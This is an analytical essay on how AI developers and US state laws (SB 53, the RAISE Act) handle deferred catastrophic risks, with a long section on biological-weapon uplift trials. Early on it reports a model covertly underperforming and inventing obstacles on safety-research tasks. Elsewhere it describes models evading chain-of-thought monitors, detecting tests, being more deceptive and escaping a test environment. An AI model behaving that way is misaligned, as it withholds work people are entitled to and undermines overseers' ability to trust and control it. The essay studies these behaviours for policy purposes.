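OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the newer model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

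This weakens the claim that OpenAI acts only on risks on its tracked list. Deception belongs mainly to undermining safeguards, which is a deferred category, but it still stopped a release. However, OpenAI relied on internal standards instead of a published threshold, so outsiders can't tell how bad the results were or whether it would make the same decision if a competitor were about to launch something better. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's tests were working, but it doesn't show whether the model could have caused severe harm.

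In November, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it for help with some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, which it presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable.

| How OpenAI framed the task | Graded items completed |
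|---|---|
| Safety research | About 10% |
| Capabilities research | About 16% |

The model completed over a third less work when it believed the purpose was safety, without disclosing that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause.

The model's behaviour seems related to its ethical doubts. Many tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. That makes a sinister explanation less likely, but it does little to solve the practical problem, because researchers who receive poor work without an explanation may conclude that a good idea has failed.

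This behaviour is very similar to sandbagging, and it could weaken safeguards by slowing the people who build them. It was not strictly sandbagging as OpenAI had defined it, because that category concerns tests of a model and these were research tasks. The experiment also shows that such behaviour can be measured. OpenAI needed only to compare scores on two versions of the same task, a method it could have tried in 2025.

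But the comparison would probably have found nothing in 2025. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the deferral may well have been right for that year's models. A team that ran the comparison on Sol and then stopped checking would have missed the problem in the next model generation.

### Whether OpenAI has promoted any deferred risk

By November 2026, OpenAI had not made any of the five Research Categories a tracked category. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models released on 17 November, lists the same three tracked categories as in April 2025.

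The ratings within those categories have risen sharply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November ratings, which put both new models at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High for self-improvement. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the existing categories, two weeks after promising a revision.

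OpenAI still tests for many of the risks it deferred. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about fifty pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, including the model's ability to evade monitors. It also has a section on unintended communication between agents. All of this is separate from the chapter on preparedness, so readers can learn a lot about the deferred risks but not what result would have stopped the release.

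The November results suggest that at least one deferred risk is growing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. This is still well short of the reliable evasion in tier 2 of the May framework. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting its findings plainly, but he sees no plan to fix the problem and expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most.

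One argument for leaving the categories as they are for now is that OpenAI has begun to manage these risks during training, which a release threshold would not do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day Reuters reported the shelved model, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to make this official. If that framework covers sandbagging and undermining safeguards, promoting them to the old list may matter less. Until then, OpenAI handles them through practices it can change more easily than a published threshold.

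### Google DeepMind's choices

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels", its term for capability thresholds. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

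OpenAI and DeepMind considered the same kind of risk with much the same evidence, but only DeepMind accepted a less certain measurement in order to have a threshold. Its decision makes it hard to argue that manipulation can't meet a reasonable standard of severity. OpenAI may still be right that a laboratory test predicts little about a real campaign.

The companies are closer on misalignment. DeepMind calls its approach exploratory, and OpenAI later described its loss-of-control tiers the same way. DeepMind assesses whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. It first published levels for this in February 2025, two months before OpenAI decided that its own autonomy scenarios were too immature to track.

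For a model that reaches the first of these levels, DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the reasoning the model writes out. It recognised that this would no longer be enough once a model could reason its way around the monitor, and said that what to do then needed further research. GPT-6.2 Astra, another company's model, has become better at evading such monitoring, which is a reason for DeepMind to treat that research as urgent.

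## AI help with biological weapons

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The first careful experiments, in early 2024, found that AI gave people little or no help. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on their strongest models, although neither had proof that the models were dangerous enough to need them. In this case, companies reconsidered a risk that had looked small and acted before anyone was hurt.

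### The trials of early 2024

Researchers in this field measure "uplift", the help a person gets from AI beyond what they could find without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to its GPT-4 model as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

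| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, so they could plausibly have come from chance. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "at most a mild uplift". But with only 100 participants, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also held each comparison to a stricter standard because it was comparing many scores. If it had looked only at total accuracy, the difference would have counted as significant.

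The experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, which refused in about a tenth of their conversations. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the other trial, run by RAND, an American research organisation. Fifteen groups of three people planned an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The plans made with a model did not differ significantly from those made without one. OpenAI thought its own slightly more worrying result might reflect its larger sample, its shorter tasks, its use of individuals instead of teams, and the unrestricted model it gave its experts.

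Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that policymakers should treat both as a starting point for better research. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that answering the question properly requires a sound theory of how AI could raise the risk and a robust way to test that theory.

Both trials measured planning and information, and participants did not have to make anything. OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological attacks have been rare. It inferred that the main obstacles were probably access to a laboratory and the skill to work in one. That was a good reason to rate the risk from GPT-4 as low.

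OpenAI left the question open, though, designing the trial as a possible "tripwire" that it could repeat with later models. It also noted that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but when testing for a dangerous capability, a missed warning may do far more harm than a false one. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore less reassuring here than in most other research.

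### A threshold that forces another look

A tripwire needs a rule for what happens once it is triggered, and Anthropic published one in September 2023 in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

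By May 2025, a model reached the policy's main weapons threshold if it could substantially help people with modest scientific training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

This made the threshold a trigger for review. Anthropic had to reassess its models after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024 because its teams were rushing evaluations instead of improving them. Such rushing is a drawback of frequent reviews, since a hurried test can miss the ability it is meant to detect.

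Before the same revision, Anthropic had relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024 it had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Most of the rules described earlier defer a risk until somebody shows that it is serious, but this one ended the deferral once the company could no longer show that the model was well below the threshold. That is closer to how aviation regulators treat an unproven aircraft.

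OpenAI also had thresholds for biology, because the risk met all five of the company's criteria for tracking. Its "High" level covered models that could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### A capability expected after 2030

While the companies were testing models, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked how much such capabilities would matter. In a 2025 study, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people without special training in biology who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study.

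The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability.

One scenario concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments and how to fix it. The experts had to suppose that if someone compared an AI model with five teams of virologists on this test in early 2026, the model would match the best team.

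| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5% means one every 67 years.

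Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thought that AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

So the forecasters were wrong about timing by at least five years. This kind of mistake is dangerous for anyone managing a backlog of deferred risks. An official in early 2025 who acted only on risks above 1% a year would have deferred this one at 0.3%, noted that it could rise to 1.5% when AI matched the virologists, and scheduled the next review for 2029, a year before the experts expected that to happen. Each step would have been sensible, but the review would have come four years late. If she had tied the review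 to the test result instead of a date, the wrong forecast would not have delayed it.

An error about danger, by contrast, would mean that 1.5% was the wrong figure for a world in which AI had passed the test. The April 2025 result can't show whether the experts made this error, because they estimated what would follow if AI passed, and nobody yet knows what will follow. Waiting to see whether epidemics occur wouldn't settle the question soon, because a decade without one is likely at either level of risk. The chance is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and about 86% if it is 1.5%.

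The 1.5% figure may also overstate what this ability adds by itself. A biologist who expected the ability in the 2030s had to imagine it arriving by early 2026. She could reasonably have concluded that, in that case, AI must be improving quickly at everything else too, and raised her estimate for that reason.

The study's most encouraging result, a drop from 1.25% to 0.4% that removes about nine-tenths of the increase, depends on measures that no single AI company controls. The experts gave the lower figure on the assumption that governments required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders, and that frontier models were proprietary and had defences against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT don't prevent misuse of a capable model that anyone can download and alter.

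### Acting without proof

When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it found the model far enough below the weapons threshold to release with ordinary safeguards. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold or cross it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early, and it expected the first version of the protections to need fixing.

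That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on several weapons-related tests, and some outside experts who probed it reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 alongside it under the older protections, because Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly. Anthropic therefore used the threshold to distinguish between models, not just as an excuse to put safeguards on everything.

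The most important new protections were classifiers, separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons as it appears. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and tightened security around the model's weights, for example by limiting how much data could leave its systems and requiring two people to authorise certain actions.

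The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so Anthropic set up exemptions for organisations it had vetted. These drawbacks were moderate, and Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 did not need them. TEPCO's managers had similarly modest options in 2008 but took none of them.

Anthropic could act in May 2025 because it was already building these safeguards in October 2024, at least seven months before it needed them. The earlier lead-time calculation supports starting early when a risk is growing fast.

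The company also made the standard easier to meet just before applying it. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal the model. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion that the company could not meet the old requirement.

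OpenAI followed a similar course. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the company's safeguards should be. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology. The product's system card acknowledged that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

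### Beginners in a real laboratory

That same summer, a nonprofit called Active Site ran the experiment that the 2024 trials had left out. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on five practical tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, equipment and safety training, but no instructions.

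Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other half had only the internet. The AI companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so refusals were much less of an obstacle than they might have been for the students in OpenAI's trial.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
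| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The people with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but the gap was one person, too small to be meaningful. They did better at growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they finished that task about six days sooner. They also generally got further through the work, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

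Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice the errors. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These results fit OpenAI's guess from 2024 that lack of hands-on skill is the main obstacle, because it is hard to learn from text what healthy cells look like.

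In a second experiment from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but the tasks were done entirely at a computer. A company that relied on computer-based tests alone would conclude that AI was turning beginners into experts, even though the laboratory results would suggest that it was barely helping them.

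The laboratory evidence deserves more weight because an attacker has to make a weapon. It is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models enabled ordinary beginners to build viruses. It also bears directly on Anthropic's decision, because Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial. If Anthropic had known these results in May 2025, it would have had a much stronger argument that Opus 4 fell below the threshold.

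It would still not have had proof, because the trial had low statistical power. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer people did. At the success rates they saw, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might reasonably worry about a doubling.

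The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything suspicious or join the separate tasks into one project. But they worked alone, had only eight weeks, and received only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

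The question is still open for later models. The trial did not test the models of 2026, which make fewer mistakes, or people with laboratory experience. Someone with a biology degree can spot a wrong answer that a beginner would follow. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who planned a catastrophic scenario on paper scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a significant difference, although even their best plans were not fully workable. Nobody seems to have run a large laboratory trial with experienced people.

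### What the forecasters learned

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a new group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came in (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
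| Median virologist's forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Median of everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about this kind of work but made the worst predictions, although the groups were too small to be certain of the ranking. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

In the first study, experts had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test. In this study, they expected AI to help beginners with lab work far more than it did. Someone who knew about only one of these mistakes would think experts were either complacent or alarmist about AI, depending on which mistake it was.

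The new group also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, with a median of 0.3%. The institute asked this question after August 2025, when AI had already matched the virologists, so if that ability had raised the risk to 1.5%, the new estimate should have been much higher. The comparison is rough because different people answered and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, but the broader definition should have raised the estimate. It seems the first group's 1.5% was partly a mistake about the danger after all, or at least that forecasters stopped believing it once the test result was no longer new.

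When they learned the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. But the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

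Individual estimates varied enormously around these medians. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of the group put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. With estimates this far apart, a company could find a respectable expert to support almost any decision.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a rewritten third version on 24 February 2026 and has revised that version four times since (Anthropic, 2026). The edition that took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) differs from the May 2025 policy in several ways that matter for biological weapons.

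| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic science training in getting or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Significant help for such people in getting and using chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Higher threshold | Substantial help for the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | A model that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons |
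| What Anthropic must establish | That a model is sufficiently far from the threshold | Whether it believes it has crossed the threshold |
| Regular review | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | A published Risk Report every three to six months |
| If safeguards fall short | No training or deployment | No unconditional promise to stop |

Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in May 2026. A model now meets it if a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is what such a team could do using the best AI of 2023, and it is fixed, like the one in OpenAI's framework.

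Reviews have become more regular and more public. Besides the Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks, it must also analyse that model within 30 days, but this rule covers misaligned behaviour and automated research, not weapons. Omitting weapons makes some sense because a model that only employees can use gives outsiders no help, but that reasoning is weaker if somebody steals the model.

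The most important change may be in what Anthropic must establish about a model. In May 2025, uncertainty about Opus 4 was enough to trigger stronger safeguards. The July 2026 policy has no such rule and only requires the company to report whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. This hardly matters for the lower threshold, because Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. But if Anthropic were as unsure about a model and the higher threshold as it was about Opus 4, it might not have to add any new safeguards.

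The old rule had become hard to follow. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that a different threshold, for automated AI research, was getting harder to rule out confidently and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. As models improve, a company that must prove they are far from every danger will eventually fail to do so, but the rule was meant for that situation.

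Anthropic weakened its promise to stop because, it says, the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic will extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and advise governments on how to detect the most worrying threats. It recommends much stronger security for the industry, enough to resist well-funded attackers, but says it can't commit to that alone.

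The argument has force, particularly for biological weapons, where one model without safeguards can undo everyone else's precautions. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them has to stop. Anthropic must still review the risk again when the review trigger is met, but its obligations after that are now much less definite.

### The judgements of September and November 2026

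In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that already exist. Sixteen months earlier, the company could not say whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. The protections were already in place, so Anthropic did not have to build them in a hurry.

In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The same underlying model is generally available as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biological safeguards. Organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who had criticised OpenAI's framework, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the model was below the threshold, but he doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

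The self-replication results support his doubt, since the success rate rose from 16% to 81% in a single release. Anthropic may still catch such a jump in time if it tests each new model before releasing it. But it would then have to hold the model back while it built safeguards, and its policy no longer unconditionally requires it to hold a model back.

Laboratory trials are too slow to give that warning. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. No full trial can be run for the higher threshold, because it would mean asking a well-funded team to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has to judge from written plans and partial tasks, and the 2025 trials showed how far results on paper can differ from results in a laboratory.

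## American frontier AI laws and the company frameworks they rely on

Anthropic could drop its unconditional promise to stop because the promise was voluntary, but it had to explain the change publicly. By February 2026, a California law required large AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and give public reasons for any material change within 30 days. New York has passed a similar law, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones.

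The state laws define which catastrophes they cover and leave companies to decide how to assess them. Whether anyone re-examines an unlikely risk therefore depends first on whether it fits the legal definition, and then on what the company wrote in its framework.

### What counts as catastrophic in California

California's law, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

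The act defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
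- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers usually read "material" as large enough to affect a sensible decision, so the word sets a likelihood threshold without giving a number. If two developers both put the yearly chance of a runaway model at 0.08%, as in the earlier illustration, one could call the risk immaterial and the other could call it material because thousands of people might die.

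Here are two invented risks under the definition:

| | Escaped model | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A model gets out of a test, copies itself across hospital networks and disables them | Hospitals install an update written by an AI model, and it corrupts their drug records |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 60 | 200 |
| Single incident? | Yes | Yes |
| Listed cause? | Yes, the model evades its developer's control | No, people asked for the code and chose to install it |
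| Catastrophic risk? | Yes, if it is foreseeable and material | No |

The faulty update hurts more people and is arguably more likely, but the law still doesn't cover it. Under the European code, a developer would at least have to decide whether such a risk was systemic. With a short list, companies know what they must look for, and hospitals can already sue over defective software. But the list also determines in advance which risks the act will ignore, however likely they are.

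Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a model working unsupervised steals $5,000 from each of 400,000 people, or $2 billion in total. Theft is on the list, but a court would have to decide whether 400,000 thefts count as a single incident.

### When a company has to look again

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word but differs on what happens later.

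| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews its framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Company releases a new or substantially modified model | It publishes a summary of its risk assessments | Same |
| Company uses models internally | It sends the state a summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
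| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovering it | Report within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| State reviews the law | Yearly from January 2027, covering which models and developers the law applies to | Yearly from January 2028, covering any part of the act |
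| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The annual review covers the framework as a whole. California also requires a company to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but a company with none could apparently comply by saying so. The European code is stricter because it requires developers to list the conditions under which their argument for safety would fail.

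The quarterly summaries address a gap, since a model can do harm inside a company long before its release. However, the company has to summarise only the assessments it has made, so officials receive nothing about a risk it has put aside without assessing, and they may not notice the omission.

Incident reports are supposed to catch what the assessments miss, but the definition of an incident is narrow. In California, developers must report the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report a catastrophic risk that materialises. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

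It is unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody. A lawyer could argue that the last kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, covered the break-in, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills at the time, not their willingness to escape. Another could answer that breaking out of a test environment isn't the same as deceiving the developer. In Europe, a model copying its own weights out of secure storage is reportable even if nobody is hurt, which seems a better rule for a danger whose first serious case could be very bad.

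Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Legislators can change the definition of "catastrophic risk" at any time, but neither the department nor any other official has to review each year whether its three listed causes are still the right ones.

The legislature did openly defer one risk. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Zhou and Freeman's experiments with television boxes suggest that time may be approaching. But the annual review is a poor way to return to this risk, because the department's instructions are to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier.

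New York's act handles reviews better than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will report on relevant developments and may recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The office can also issue regulations requiring more reporting, without waiting for legislators. New York's act requires companies' frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California's requires only a description of their approach.

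Neither state lets officials block a model because it looks dangerous. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have passed laws based on safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's fines are small for companies of this size. A million-dollar fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and would have to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions," as the advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). That is a fair description, but the act makes tips more likely by protecting employees who work on these risks from retaliation and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

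### What the companies have written down

Because companies choose their own methods, the frameworks matter as much as the statutes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation. They weighted 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave each company a percentage score on each criterion.

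Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any company on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
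| Identification: finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: estimating risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

Governance has the largest gap, and companies could close much of it by copying each other. But for analysis, even the best practices in the industry add up to only 28%, which suggests that companies don't yet know how to do this part well.

All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they will tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. If a company has never said what level of risk is too high, outsiders can't tell when a deferred risk has reached that level.

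Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. This is understandable for safeguards that nobody has invented. But readers of such a framework can't estimate how long the safeguards will take to build, so they can't tell whether the company will start in time.

Most frameworks also left the important decisions open, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. They often didn't make clear who had the final say. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could decline across the industry without any company falling behind the others.

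Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post. An internal auditor's job includes finding promised reviews that never took place. A busy safety team can easily forget an overdue review of a risk rated "unlikely", and under most of these companies' frameworks, nobody outside that team was responsible for noticing.

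The scores need some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, and a company could be doing much more than its framework promises. OpenAI, for example, tests for several risks that it doesn't formally track. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's researchers, and others. A company that disagreed with their model of good practice would lose marks. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

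The written commitments still matter more than they used to, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, though not for abandoning a good practice that was never in it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can break a commitment to retest "every three months", but it can hardly break one to retest "as appropriate". New York's requirement for detail should help prevent such vague commitments, if its new office insists on it.

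Another weak point was finding new kinds of risk, on which most companies scored near zero. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the European code and found similar results.

| Company | What its framework offered for finding unknown risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No specified step before release to look for new kinds of risk, though it tests for attacks and pays people who report flaws |
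| OpenAI | Similar testing and payments, aimed at unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats |
| Google DeepMind | A promise to keep assessing whether other areas could cause severe harm |
| Meta | Workshops with experts to identify new catastrophes, then new tests for any they find |
| xAI | No explicit process, though it wanted more realistic tests |

The institute found no published framework from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Paying people to find flaws is useful, but it mostly reveals new ways around existing safeguards and is less likely to reveal a danger that nobody has built a safeguard for. Of the five processes, only Meta's set out how a newly imagined danger would lead to a new test.

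### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise the more basic objection that a list of known dangers doesn't show how large the total risk is. They reviewed frameworks from five companies, mostly versions from early 2025. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the essay gives only their own views.

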